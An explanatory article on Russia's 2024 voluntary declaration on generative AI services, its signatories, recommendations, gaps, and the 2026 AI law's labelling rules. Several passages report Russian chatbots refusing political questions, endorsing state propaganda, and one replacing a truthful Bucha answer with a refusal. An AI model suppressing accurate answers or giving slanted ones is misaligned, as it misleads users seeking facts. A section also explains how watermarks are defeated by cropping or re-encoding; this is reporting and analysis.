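# Russia's 2024 Declaration on the Responsible Development and Use of Generative AI Services

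## How the declaration came about and who signed it

On 13 March 2024, a group of Russian technology companies, universities and one research institute adopted the Declaration on the responsible development and use of services in the field of generative artificial intelligence, a set of voluntary recommendations. Generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, produces text, speech, images, sound or video in response to a user's request. The full text, AI Alliance Russia's *Декларация об ответственной разработке и использовании сервисов в сфере генеративного искусственного интеллекта* (2024), is four pages long and has a preamble, four general clauses, 14 recommendations for developers and 9 for users.

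Joining the declaration is voluntary. It builds on the AI Ethics Code, a national code that Russian companies and universities first signed in 2021, and applies it to generative AI services. These services include products that create content at a user's request, such as chatbots, and the tools other developers use to build such products, such as access to a model through a programming interface.

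The signing took place in Moscow during the AI Day of the international exhibition "Russia", according to MTS AI, a signatory and AI company owned by the telecoms group MTS. Its executive director, Dmitry Markov, signed for the company. Markov commented that day on the quality of the data developers use to train models, a subject on which the declaration makes no recommendation.

### The AI Alliance and its ethics code

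Large companies including Sber and Yandex founded the AI Alliance in 2019. Sber is the brand of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which the state controls, and Yandex runs the country's main search engine. The Alliance lobbies for its members and also does a lot of drafting with the government. For example, AI Alliance Russia's *AI Alliance members push for easier exports of AI technology* (2024) reports that members spent two years working with the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control on a decree that tripled the number of cases in which a civilian AI product needs no export licence, and that the prime minister then signed it.

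A presidential instruction listed on the national AI portal's *Regulatory* page also tasks the Presidential Administration, the government and the Alliance with preparing a decree to amend the national AI strategy. In February 2024 the Alliance set up a Science Council and picked three researchers from Skoltech university for it (Skoltech, 2024). Skoltech signed the declaration a month later.

The idea of an ethics code came from Vladimir Putin. At the AI Journey conference in November 2019, he suggested that companies and professionals consider writing moral rules for how people and AI interact, according to the state news agency TASS's report *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*. In December 2020 he told the AI community to draw up an internal code, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko later recalled. The Alliance drafted the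 code during 2021. It worked with the Ministry of Economic Development and the government's Analytical Center, according to HSE University, whose experts took part. Chernyshenko said about 500 experts were involved.

The first organisations signed the Code on 26 October 2021 at an AI ethics forum at TASS in Moscow, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. HSE University's list has 17 signatories, counting HSE itself, and the national portal gives the same number. The list includes Sber, Yandex, the social media group VK, the telecoms companies MTS and Rostelecom, the oil company Gazprom Neft, the nuclear corporation Rosatom and several universities. RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021) includes two signatories missing from HSE's list, the Russian Direct Investment Fund and Skoltech, so the true number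 for that day may be slightly higher.

### From the 2023 conference to the declaration

The declaration has a similar origin, though a less direct one. ITMO University in St Petersburg, which signed the declaration, traces it to "a series of presidential orders" that followed the AI Journey conference of 24 November 2023. At the conference, Putin warned against a Western monopoly in AI and promised a much more ambitious national strategy, according to *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

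The Kremlin published the orders in January 2024. One required the government to provide for the development of large generative models for key sectors of the economy, to raise productivity, according to TASS's *Putin instructs to develop big generative AI models for economy*. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, describe another as requiring the government to work with the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on amending the law to identify who is liable for harm to life, health or property during the testing or use of AI.

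Russia chaired BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, in 2024. Putin ordered the government and the foreign ministry to put ethical standards for AI on the group's agenda by 1 March. In the same list of orders, he recommended that Sberbank and the Alliance support discussion of the international AI agenda and the "ethical aspects of using such technologies" with BRICS members and others, according to *AI ethics issue to be in agenda of Russian presidency in BRICS* (2024), a TASS dispatch published by Nairobi Business Monthly.

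None of these items is an order to write a declaration on generative AI. The closest is the recommendation to Sberbank and the Alliance, which concerns international discussion. Unless a less reported item on the Kremlin's list is more specific, ITMO's account probably describes a sequence of events more than a commission. The president had raised generative models and AI ethics separately, and the Alliance produced a document that combined them.

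The new strategy itself is a somewhat better fit. On 15 February 2024 Putin signed Decree No. 124, which rewrote much of the National AI Strategy, the 2019 plan that runs to 2030. TASS counted around 40 pages of changes. The revision brought large generative models into state policy by name. Neznamov and colleagues explain that they are among ten newly defined terms. The list of areas for regulation also grew from 9 to 28. The strategy's aims for generative models are mostly permissive. The state is to remove unjustified legal constraints on building and using them, define the limits of the developer's responsibility, and create the conditions for training them on big data.

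The revised strategy also includes a provision on improving the rules of AI ethics and a related target for 80% of citizens to trust AI technologies by 2030, up from 55% in 2022. The declaration followed four weeks later. Drafting had presumably begun before the decree, but a public promise of good conduct from the main developers suited the policy.

The declaration also suited the developers. ITMO's rector, Vladimir Vasilyev, argued at the time that Russia should use recommendations like these to consider the pitfalls of AI in advance, "instead of trying to fix mistakes with bans after the fact". Russia had no general AI law then, and the State Duma did not pass one until July 2026.

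### Nine names and a count of ten

MTS AI names nine signatories. The companies are Sber, Yandex and MTS AI itself. The universities are HSE University, Skoltech, Innopolis University, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) and ITMO University. The ninth signatory is the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS).

Eight of the nine initial signatories appear in one or other of the two lists of organisations that signed the AI Ethics Code at its launch in October 2021. The parent company of the ninth, MTS AI, also signed the Code then. Some of the Code's founding signatories, including VK, Rostelecom and Rosatom, were not among the nine.

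The Alliance gives a different total. In May 2026 its English page, AI Alliance Russia's *Declaration on responsible use of generative AI*, introduced a list of participants, but its text gave only the figure ten and no names. The Alliance has published the names of the Code's signatories, in AI Alliance Russia's *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ*. The Declaration's tenth organisation remains unidentified, and could be a late joiner or a signatory that MTS AI left out. The figure may also be unreliable, because the Alliance shows the same total on the page of a sister document, AI Alliance Russia's *Declaration on responsible export of AI technologies and software based on them*. The same ten organisations may have signed both, or somebody may have copied one page to make the other and left the number unchanged. Nine is therefore the safer number to cite.

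Either way, few if any organisations have joined since the ceremony. If ten is correct, at most one has joined in more than two years, so VK and the online bank T-Bank, two obvious candidates, cannot both have joined in that time, and there is no sign that either has.

The Code, by contrast, kept gaining signatories. RUSSOFT, the software industry's association, reported at the launch that at least a hundred companies would presumably join by the end of 2021. According to the national portal, the Code had more than 160 signatories by the end of 2022. AI Alliance Russia's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) reports that 423 organisations joined at a technology congress in Russia on 18 September 2024, bringing the total to 820.

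That one ceremony more than doubled the list, but many of the new signatories made only a limited commitment. Two associations, RUSSOFT and a body of AI laboratories, brought in their members as "associate signatories", a new status for those who declare adherence to the Code but don't take part in the mechanisms for carrying it out. Ten organisations signed separately, so most of the 423 seem to have been associates. By 2025 the total had passed 900. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) reports that more than 80 of these were foreign companies, while Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* gives the same total but only "more than 50" international companies.

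Nine or ten organisations signed the declaration, compared with 900 for the Code it extends to generative AI. The simplest explanation is that few Russian organisations build generative models. Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT dominated the domestic market at the end of 2024, as Reuters reported in *Russia teams up with BRICS to create AI alliance, Putin says*, and both companies signed on the first day. Yakov & Partners' consultancy report *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2023) put the number of countries worldwide actively developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, at about ten, including Russia. A ministry or an oil company with no generative AI service has no use for advice on testing one before launch or monitoring it afterwards. Many such bodies did sign the Code, which covers AI of every kind.

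This explains a good part of the gap but probably not all of it. The declaration's definition of a generative AI service covers any firm that builds its own chatbot on somebody else's model, and such firms must far outnumber model makers. Nine of its recommendations are for users, a group that now includes a large share of Russian companies. Six of the nine known signatories are universities or research institutes, which do not run the country's popular chatbots.

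Differences in recruitment may help explain why the Code has more signatories than the declaration. The Code gained signatories through forums, mass signings and whole associations joining at once, with officials from the president's office attending. Organisations join the declaration by emailing a completed form to the Alliance. Even people close to the project seem to give the declaration little thought. Andrey Neznamov chairs the Code Commission, which oversees the Code's implementation, but the 2025 survey of Russian AI regulation that he and two Sberbank colleagues wrote has a paragraph on the Code and does not mention the declaration.

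### Titles and civilian scope

The declaration has several English names, which a reader could easily take for separate documents. The Russian title translates literally as "Declaration on the Responsible Development and Use of Generative AI Services". The Alliance's English page shortens this to "Declaration on responsible use of generative AI", and MTS AI calls it the "Declaration on Responsible Development of GenAI". Each short form leaves out either development or use, and both leave out "services". That last omission matters because nearly all the recommendations for developers concern running a service that people use, and hardly any concern building the underlying model.

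A more substantial difference concerns military uses. AI Alliance Russia describes the declaration on its page as "applicable exclusively to civilian developments", but the Russian text has no such limit. Its first clause addresses those involved in generative AI, without exception, and neither the other clauses nor the 23 recommendations mention civilian or military purposes.

Clause 1.3 of AI Alliance Russia's export declaration, *Декларация об ответственном экспорте технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2024), limits that document to AI systems that have exclusively civilian, non-military purposes and are not on the government's list of controlled goods and technologies. The clauses of the generative AI declaration contain no civilian limit, although its web page describes a civilian scope in nearly the same words as the export declaration's page. The phrase may have been copied from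 one page to the other, or it may equally reflect what the drafters intended all along. As the text stands, a company that builds generative tools for the army could sign the generative AI declaration without contradicting any of its clauses. The Alliance could add a civilian limit under the fourth clause, which allows supplements that adapt the declaration to particular categories of participants.

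## What it asks of developers and users on safety

The declaration's third general clause defines a generative AI service. In the Russian text that AI Alliance Russia published, the term means either a technological solution that uses AI to let people create content with a prompt or other request, or a tool for building such products. The content ranges from speech and text to "other electronic messages". This definition covers chatbots, image generators and access to a model through an API, the programming interface that one company's software uses to send requests to another company's model.

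The definition fits other cases less well. A model that a laboratory has trained but not offered to anyone is hardly a service. A model that anyone can download looks like a tool for developers, but the company that released it can't monitor what other people's copies produce, and monitoring is one of the main recommendations.

The most common unclear case is probably a company that builds on another company's model. Suppose a small firm runs a homework chatbot that sends each question to Sber's GigaChat through an API. Both companies then provide a generative AI service, and the recommendations address both as "developers". The text does not define that word or divide the safety work between the two companies. Only Sber can retrain the model, but it may not know that the firm's customers are ten years old. The firm knows its customers and receives their complaints.

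The AI Ethics Code, also published by AI Alliance Russia, is better on this point. It lists developers, data suppliers, operators, customers and others separately, and ties each one's responsibility to its role and its real influence on the harm. Because the declaration elaborates the Code, a signatory could borrow that rule, but would still have to work out how it applies to an API.

### Before and after launch

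The declaration's first and broadest recommendation for developers is to make their services safe and reliable, and to take measures against abuse and the creation of "incorrect information", a term it does not define.

The second recommendation is closer to a procedure. Before launch, developers should test the service thoroughly and set up a system for monitoring it. After launch, they should follow that system, use what they find to prevent the service from producing incorrect information again, and improve the monitoring itself. A competent software company would do most of this anyway. The text doesn't specify how thorough the testing must be, which hazards it should cover, or which results should delay a launch, and developers don't have to show their results to anyone. A company could therefore claim to have followed the recommendation whether it tested for an afternoon or for six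 months.

The declaration also recommends that developers assemble a team of experts from different fields to check the service's output against moral norms and the service itself for resistance to hacking and for information security. Few people can do both, which may be why it recommends several fields. The team isn't asked to check whether the answers are true, though a developer could add a doctor or a historian to look for mistakes. The experts can all come from inside the company.

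The declaration also asks developers to publish an email address or feedback form for complaints, analyse reports of "incorrect and unlawful" output, and take them into account when they rework the service. It doesn't mention replying to complaints, so people who send them may never learn whether they led to a change.

The Declaration's last recommendation for developers is to publish information about new capabilities and functions and, where it matters to users, about problems they have found. The part about problems is more demanding, since companies usually announce new features anyway. The Code already recommends that developers tell one another about critical vulnerabilities they discover. The Declaration recommends informing users as well, though the developer decides which problems matter to them.

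### Protecting users

Under the declaration, developers should take "reasonable measures" so that every group of users, including minors, can use the service safely. Age checks, parental controls or a separate mode for children could all qualify, but the text mentions none of them. Developers should also make users more aware that AI can make mistakes, and a line of text under the chat window would arguably be enough to do this.

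Much of the rest concerns documentation. Developers should publish terms of use and a link to the declaration. The terms or another document should remind users that they must not create information to cause harm and that they are responsible for spreading incorrect information. These reminders protect the company at least as much as the user. The declaration separately recommends telling people that a service uses generative AI and labelling what it produces.

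The recommendation on ownership is more useful. It asks developers to state their position on who holds the rights to content made with the service and whether any limits apply, for example on commercial use. A designer who wants to sell a logo made with an image generator needs to know this beforehand. The word "position" is careful, because a company's statement can't settle a question of copyright law. The declaration doesn't state whether the user, the developer or nobody owns a generated picture.

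The three remaining recommendations are general. The declaration asks developers to carry out interdisciplinary research on the effects of generative AI and to reduce the bad ones where necessary. It also asks them to respect the values and traditions of different peoples, cultures and religions, to share their experience of running services ethically, and to write joint standards. Those standards could be the most important item on the list if they supplied the thresholds that the recommendation on testing lacks.

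### The nine recommendations for users

The declaration asks users not to use generative AI to cause harm or break the law, and not to deliberately create incorrect information. Its second recommendation is a reminder that the law punishes people for spreading unlawful information even if AI produced it. This adds nothing to users' legal duties, though it may correct the belief that the machine is to blame. The reminder covers only spreading information, not searching for it. Russia has had rules against "deliberately searching the internet for extremist materials" since September 2025, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Russia 2025*, and the declaration gives no advice on whether asking a chatbot a question counts as a search.

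The third recommendation is to report incorrect output to the developer, which will help make the service better and safer. Its wording is a little strange because it applies "if you created" incorrect information with the service, which makes the user the author even when the model got something wrong. In the developers' half of the document, by contrast, the feedback form is for incorrect information created by the service.

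The fourth recommendation is that people should not use generative AI where a task obviously calls for their own creative contribution, such as school essays, exams and qualification tests. The academic examples are unsurprising, since five of the nine known signatories are universities. The recommendation also rules out any use that could mislead others, which is much broader and would cover things such as faked photographs.

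Under the declaration, users should also know the limits that law or business practice places on AI in their profession, and should explain clearly what conditions and limits apply in their field and organisation. The text doesn't specify whether they should explain this to colleagues or to clients.

The other three give much the same advice. No technology is perfect, generative AI is only one of the user's tools, and anyone who uses it as a source of information should keep its limits in mind. One also says users should take particular care when children use these services. This is good advice, but it leaves the final check on an answer to the user, who may know least about the subject.

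### "Incorrect information"

The Russian term некорректная информация appears in seven of the 23 recommendations. Developers should prevent and monitor for such information, and users should report it, so what the declaration asks of both groups depends largely on the term's meaning. In everyday Russian, the adjective некорректная can describe a wrong figure in a table or a tactless remark. The declaration's only example is content that contradicts the law or generally accepted moral norms.

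An invented date or a wrong calculation does neither. The declaration was probably meant to cover such mistakes, since it also asks developers to warn users about errors, and MTS AI described it as countering "unreliable information". But it is inconsistent about how unlawful content relates to incorrect content. It asks developers to analyse reports of "incorrect and unlawful" information, as though these were separate things, while its advice to users treats unlawful content as an example of incorrect content.

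This drafting fault matters more in Russia than it would in a country with few limits on speech, because in Russia a true statement can be a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Briefing Paper on the Human Rights Situation in the Russian Federation* (2026) counts 741 people who have faced criminal prosecution for "false information" about the armed forces or for "discrediting" them since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in 2022. In June 2026 a Moscow court sentenced Maksim Kruglov, a deputy head of the opposition party Yabloko, to seven years in prison over two social media posts. One cited UN data on civilian casualties in Mariupol, and the other mentioned civilians killed in Bucha.

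A chatbot that gave the same facts could therefore be producing "incorrect information" in the only sense the declaration illustrates. A developer following the recommendation on monitoring would look for such answers and stop the service from giving them. But a false answer that matched the official account would not break any Russian law.

Developers would face this pressure even without the declaration. In May 2024, two months after the signing, Valery Fadeyev, head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, complained at a forum in St Petersburg that Yandex's assistant Alice and its rival Marusya would not answer "Who does Donbas belong to?" and "What happened in Bucha?". Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's director of AI development, replied that some topics carried a risk of criminal prosecution and that a wrong answer would most likely have led to a ban, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's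 *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024).

Fadeyev complained that the assistants stayed silent, and he noted that ChatGPT at least gave both sides. Igor Ashmanov, another council member, did not want assistants to give both sides. "The child should have one answer," he said, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024).

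Larger tests have found similar results. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about figures born in Russia, and both had very high refusal rates in Russian. Many refusals repeated the same text for different figures. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic. Some refusals may have been reasonable because the model had little information about the person, and the versions tested are now old.

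By January 2026 Alice was no longer avoiding such questions in Russian. In an audit described in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026), it refused none of seven questions about the war in Russian and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its answers (86%). In English it refused 86% of the questions. Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice writing a truthful English answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. He calls this deliberate censorship, although he states in his methodology, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, that it does not aim to prove intent.

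Seven questions is a small sample, but the replaced answer is hard to explain unless something checks Alice's output after the model writes it. Alice is also the most important service here because it had a 67% share in a study of AI use in Russia in the first quarter of 2026, according to www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026).

An online writer who posts as iva put 21 politically sensitive questions to a GigaChat 3 model running outside Sber's own service. In Russian, the model refused three and showed a pro-Russian bias in three more, while the Chinese model Qwen showed a pro-government bias in 19 of 21 answers to comparable questions in Chinese. This was a quick check, and another AI model wrote the questions and analysed the answers. If the result holds up, much of the control over Russian chatbots may come from the filters around the model.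 These filters are part of the service, so the declaration covers them, but it does not ask developers to tell users when a filter has removed an answer.

### A wrong dose

A less political example shows other gaps. A ten-year-old with a fever asks a homework chatbot how many paracetamol tablets to take, and it gives the adult dose.

Testing before launch might have caught this if the company had tested questions about medicine. The expert team might also have caught it if it included a doctor who looked beyond morals and security. The recommendation on minors is the most relevant to this case, but developers could follow it in different ways. One could reasonably make the chatbot refuse questions about doses, or send the child to a parent or pharmacist. Another could decide that a general warning about mistakes was reasonable enough.

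The declaration advises users to take particular care with children's use of generative AI. This responsibility presumably falls on parents, since young children are unlikely to read the terms of use.

If the mother notices the mistake and writes to the developer, the developer should analyse her report and take it into account when improving the chatbot, because the dose is incorrect in the ordinary sense. It should also publish the problem if it thinks this is important for users. The Declaration does not require anyone to answer her, correct the fault by a certain date or warn other children who received the same advice. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, the Declaration does not specify which company should make the correction, or whether the chatbot's developer must pass the complaint on.

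The declaration could have given more specific guidance. *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024) covers 42 ethical questions, with separate entries on using AI to treat oneself and on limiting the topics a chatbot will discuss. Andrey Neznamov, the Code Commission's chairman, edited it, with Kraynov as scientific editor. The paper states that a special chatbot can assist with psychological help only if it follows a clear protocol from a specialist or can refer the person to one. If the declaration had included a similar sentence about medicines, the homework firm would have known what to do.

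### What the text leaves out

At the signing, Dmitry Markov of MTS AI rightly stressed the quality of training data, since a model trained on bad medical pages is more likely to suggest wrong doses. Yet the declaration doesn't cover where the data should come from, how developers should check it, or what they owe the people whose works it includes, though it does cover rights to the output. The Code does recommend good-quality, representative datasets, obtained lawfully from reliable sources. State policy has concentrated on increasing the supply of data. According to Neznamov and colleagues, the revised national strategy's regulatory aims are largely to make data available to developers, with the anonymisation of personal and health data as a key tool.

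The declaration also leaves out personal data. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, but it gives no advice on whether a company may keep these conversations or train on them. Russia's personal data law applies regardless, and the Code refers to it, but a document about generative AI was an obvious place to add guidance on these conversations.

No recommendation involves an outside audit. The developer does the testing, picks the experts and reads the complaints. Even the Code goes slightly further, welcoming risk assessment by a neutral third party or an official body for critical applications "in special cases", provided this does not harm the developer's trade secrets.

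The declaration's largest gap concerns dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and loss of human control over AI systems. Its recommendation against abuse could be read to cover dangerous capabilities, but it does not ask developers to find out what their models could help a malicious user do. It does not mention loss of control. ITMO University's rector said the declaration's principles would let developers and users account for most of the risks they face when starting to work with AI. That may be fair for a company launching an ordinary chatbot, but much less so for the few signatories that train large models.

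The declaration omits two provisions of the Code, which was written a year before ChatGPT appeared. The first, on AI that improves itself, recommends that developers cooperate in identifying ways in which someone might create "strong", or general-purpose, AI and in preventing the threats from it, and it places the use of such AI under state control. The second calls for human oversight of every AI system, including the ability to cancel its significant decisions where this is reasonable. The declaration's safety recommendations are almost all about the content a service produces, and they give little guidance to developers whose systems can also act on their own.

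## Labelling generated content, in the declaration and in the 2026 law

Three of the declaration's recommendations make developers responsible for openness about AI. The fifth is to tell users that a service uses generative AI. The sixth is to label what the service produces, and the ninth, a list of things to publish online, includes a tool for checking hidden labels. The notice helps people using the service, while the label helps people who later come across a picture or recording and may not know where it came from.

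### What the declaration asks

In the Russian text that AI Alliance Russia published, developers should tell users about the AI "where this is possible and not obvious". The second condition is sensible, since people using an image generator already know that AI makes the pictures. The notice matters more on a bank's support page, for example, where a customer may think an employee is typing the answers. The word "possible" is harder to explain, because almost any service has room for a line of text, and a voice assistant can mention the AI at the start of a call.

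The recommendation on labelling leaves the developer much more freedom. The developer should label content only where this is "reasonably applicable and justified" given the specifics of the service. The label can be visible, or hidden in the file where only a tool can detect it, "depending on expediency and technical possibility". The developer decides whether all these conditions are met. An image service could decide that visible labels would drive away designers who pay for clean pictures and that hidden ones cost too much, then label nothing and still say it had followed the recommendation.

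Some discretion makes sense, because the recommendation covers text as well as pictures. A label on an email drafted with a chatbot and then half rewritten would give the recipient very little information. But the declaration could have limited that discretion to such cases and recommended a label on every realistic video of a real person.

The declaration recommends that developers publish a checking tool only if they "considered it necessary" to use hidden labels. This condition is reasonable, because a hidden label that outsiders can't check is useful mainly to the company that added it. But it also means that only companies that add hidden labels take on the extra work of providing a tool. Each tool would presumably find only its own developer's labels, so somebody with a suspicious video would have to try one tool after another. Developers could avoid this by agreeing on a common format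 under the recommendation on joint standards.

### How a hidden label works

A developer can put a hidden label in two places. The easier one is the metadata, the information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound, such as the date and camera model. The generator adds a line recording that AI made the file, and it can sign that line cryptographically so that any change can be detected. Removing the line is much easier than changing it undetected, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and many platforms strip metadata from uploads.

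The other place for a label is in the content itself, as a hidden mark that engineers call a watermark. For example, a black-and-white picture might have a million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. A secret key divides the pixels at random into two halves. The generator raises every pixel in one half by one step and lowers every pixel in the other half by one step, a change too small to see. The checking tool has the same key, so it can compare the average brightness of the two halves. In an ordinary picture, they differ only by chance, typically by about 0.1 of a step. In the marked picture, they differ by about 2 steps, which almost never happens by chance.

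The tool relies on each pixel's position. If somebody crops a few rows off the top, every pixel moves, the tool sorts them into the wrong halves, and the difference between the halves falls to what chance would produce. Re-encoding, which happens whenever a program saves a video in another format or at a smaller size, also damages the watermark, because compression saves space by discarding detail that people don't notice, and watermarks are designed to go unnoticed.

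Better watermarking systems survive many of these edits. They repeat the pattern and search for it at different positions and sizes, or they use a neural network trained to hide marks that survive ordinary compression. A developer can also make the mark stronger, though too strong a mark spoils the picture. A determined person can still defeat these systems by combining several edits or having another AI model redraw the whole image.

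An image's pixels can hide a watermark. In text, a chatbot can create one by favouring some words over others according to a secret rule, and a detection tool then counts how often those words appear. This can work in a long essay but hardly in a two-line answer, and rewriting the essay weakens the mark.

Finding a hidden label is therefore good evidence that AI made the file, but finding none is very weak evidence that it didn't. The declaration doesn't mention that a public tool also helps forgers, who can keep editing and checking a video until the tool finds nothing.

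### From a duty to an option

One Russian bill on generated video, which the law firm KKMP analysed, had this problem. It called for a machine-readable mark in the video's metadata, with the date and an identifier for the site's owner. The mark had to survive copying and downloading and be impossible to remove without "special technical means", but an ordinary screen recorder could probably have made a copy without it. The bill set fines for owners of sites and other information resources, up to 500,000 roubles for a company.

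In June 2026 the State Duma rejected a wider bill by the deputies Dmitry Gusev, Alexei Zhuravlev and Mikhail Delyagin. It would have required a "Made by AI" mark on anything generated, including text, according to the trade site Sostav. Gusev argued that 70% of citizens can't tell a generated video from a real one. Anyone who posted an unmarked AI video on social media would be held responsible, and he said checking would be very easy and need no extra spending. Anton Gorelkin, who spoke against the bill, called it hard to implement. The deputies behind it hadn't settled at what stage the mark would be applied or how responsibility for its accuracy would work.

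The government was meanwhile preparing its own AI bill. The Ministry of Digital Development held a consultation on it from 18 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology policy. That draft gave separate duties to the model's developer, the system's operator, the service's owner and the user. KKMP explained that a firm offering the public a service built on somebody else's model through an API would have been both operator and owner. This would have helped with the homework chatbot that runs on GigaChat, because the declaration doesn't specify how the work should be divided. The service's owner would have had to tell users about the AI, label the output in a form that both people and machines could read, and state who held the rights to it. The declaration recommends all three, and the draft would have made them law.

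By 22 June the labelling duty had been dropped. *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (www1.ru, 2026) reported that developers and platforms would only have to give users the opportunity to label content. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Denuo, attributes several other cuts, including the rules on liability, to criticism from the presidential council on civil legislation, but doesn't give that reason for the change to labelling. Gorelkin's objections may have mattered, since the Duma had sided with him less than two weeks earlier and a government duty would have raised many of the same questions.

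Deputies then approved the bill in all three readings within two days, CNews reported, finishing on 8 July. The upper house approved it on 17 July. Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ, and its general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The labelling rules take effect on 1 March 2027, according to *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), a law firm summary from sl.legal.

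### What the law requires

The 2026 AI law covers only large foundation models, meaning programs with at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that can do many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. A billion is a low threshold, since Denuo notes that businesses now use models of three billion and up. The requirement to do many tasks probably excludes more programs than the size requirement does. A program that only swaps faces or clones voices may well fall outside the law, even though it is an obvious tool for making fake videos. The declaration has no such limit and would apply to that program if its maker had signed.

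For models the law covers, users choose whether to label content. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) says the rule will "allow users" to add a warning to audiovisual material. The rule does not cover text, so it does not require a labelling option for a chatbot that writes a false news story.

Two kinds of company have to make the choice possible. Whoever provides the model must let the user put a warning in the generated audio, video or image file, and the owner of a large platform must let people add one when they post. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists four conditions for the platform's duty:

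- People use the platform to create personal pages and distribute information.
- The information is in Russian or another language of the peoples of Russia.
- The platform can carry advertising aimed at consumers in Russia.
- More than 500,000 Russian users visit it within 24 hours.

A news site with no user pages escapes, however many readers it has.

The user and the provider settle the label's format, content and placement by agreement. Few users negotiate with the provider of an image generator, so in practice the provider will usually set these details in its terms of use. A developer that took the declaration seriously could use those terms to require a visible label on realistic videos, which the law seems to allow but doesn't require.

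One other recommendation becomes binding. From March 2027, anyone who provides a large foundation model must tell users who owns the rights to what they make with it, and on what terms they can access, use and save the results. This is firmer than the declaration, which asks only for the developer's "position". The duty may also apply to hobbyists. An article on the Russian Linux site linux.org.ru explains that a private person can't be a "developer" under the law but can still count as someone who provides access to a model. The law's duties on security, operating rules and technical documentation resemble some of the declaration's advice, but they apply only to developers of "sovereign" and "national" models, statuses that the state grants to Russian developers' models and that bring state support. None of the three law firms mentions a duty to tell users that a service uses AI. According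 to sl.legal, the authorities had not yet introduced specific penalties as of August, so the law's requirements are only weakly binding for now.

### A fake video of a governor

Suppose a man uses a Russian video generator to make a realistic clip of a regional governor announcing that banks will stop paying out cash. He posts it on a social network with several million daily users.

If the generator's developer has signed the declaration, it should consider labelling this clip, and it would have trouble arguing that a label was unreasonable. If the developer adds a hidden label, the label may not survive when the network re-encodes the video on upload. If it does survive, a journalist can find it only if she guesses which developer's tool to try. The declaration has no recommendations for platforms, so it gives the network no role.

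From March 2027, the law would require the network to let the man attach a warning to the clip. The generator's provider would have to do the same if its model is a large foundation model. He ignores both options, because the clip only works if people believe it. Neither he nor the two companies have broken the labelling rules, though he may well have broken other laws.

A stricter rule would apply if the clip were campaign material. In April 2026 the Duma passed a law that requires people's written consent before an election campaign uses an AI-made version of their image or voice, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026). Labelling the clip would presumably not remove the need for consent.

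A teenager who makes the same clip as a joke has no strong reason to hide that he used AI, and he would probably leave a label in place if the generator had added one. Under the declaration the developer should add that label, but under the law the teenager has to remember to add it himself.

### The dispute over mandatory labels

Two proposals to restore the duty appeared within a month of the signing. On 17 August, Communist faction deputies Nina Ostanina, Sergei Obukhov, Alexei Kornienko and Mikhail Matveev submitted a bill to amend the new law, the parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. The bill would require providers of large foundation models to label any content people created or altered with them, in a format set by the government.

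The other draft came from a working group of the presidential council on civil legislation, which had criticised the government's original bill. This draft would put the duty on users. CNews reported that the state would set the format of the warning but that nobody had yet defined the liability for leaving it out. As of 18 August 2026, both drafts were still proposals.

| Text | Who acts | What they do | Material | Stage |
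|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Developer | Labels where it judges this reasonable | All generated content, including text | Voluntary since March 2024 |
| Gusev's bill | Person who posts, in his example | Adds a "Made by AI" mark | All generated content, including text | Rejected in June 2026 |
| 2026 AI law | User, with the provider and large platforms | User may label; the companies must make it possible | Audio and visual | Labelling rules start 1 March 2027 |
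| Communist deputies' bill | Provider | Must label | Material that a large foundation model creates or alters | Submitted in August 2026 |
| Working group's draft | User | Must label | Images, audio and video | Draft in August 2026 |

Supporters of a duty to label are mainly worried about deception. According to RIA Novosti, the Communist deputies also want to reduce the crimes that generated material makes possible. Their bill has a clear advantage over a duty on users because a provider can label every file automatically. The man with the governor's video, who ignored the option to label, would also ignore a duty to do so.

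It also answers part of Gorelkin's objection, because the label would go on when the model makes the file. It doesn't settle who is responsible if someone crops the label out, or how much use of AI requires one. "Altered" could cover a holiday photo from which a model has removed a stranger, and if half the pictures on a social network carry a label, people will stop reading it.

The more basic objection is that labels don't stop the people who do the most harm. Experts told the radio station Business FM in July that voluntary labelling could become an area for self-regulation but would not by itself solve the problem of deepfakes and fraud. CNews reported similar doubts in August about whether mandatory labels would work against deepfakes. The doubters are probably right about fraud. A fraudster can download an open model and run it at home, with no provider to label the output. Gusev's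 claim that marks are easy to check applies only to content that has been marked. To catch an unmarked fake, an inspector would first have to recognise it as generated, which Gusev said 70% of people can't do. Wide labelling might even help fraudsters if viewers came to assume that unlabelled videos were real.

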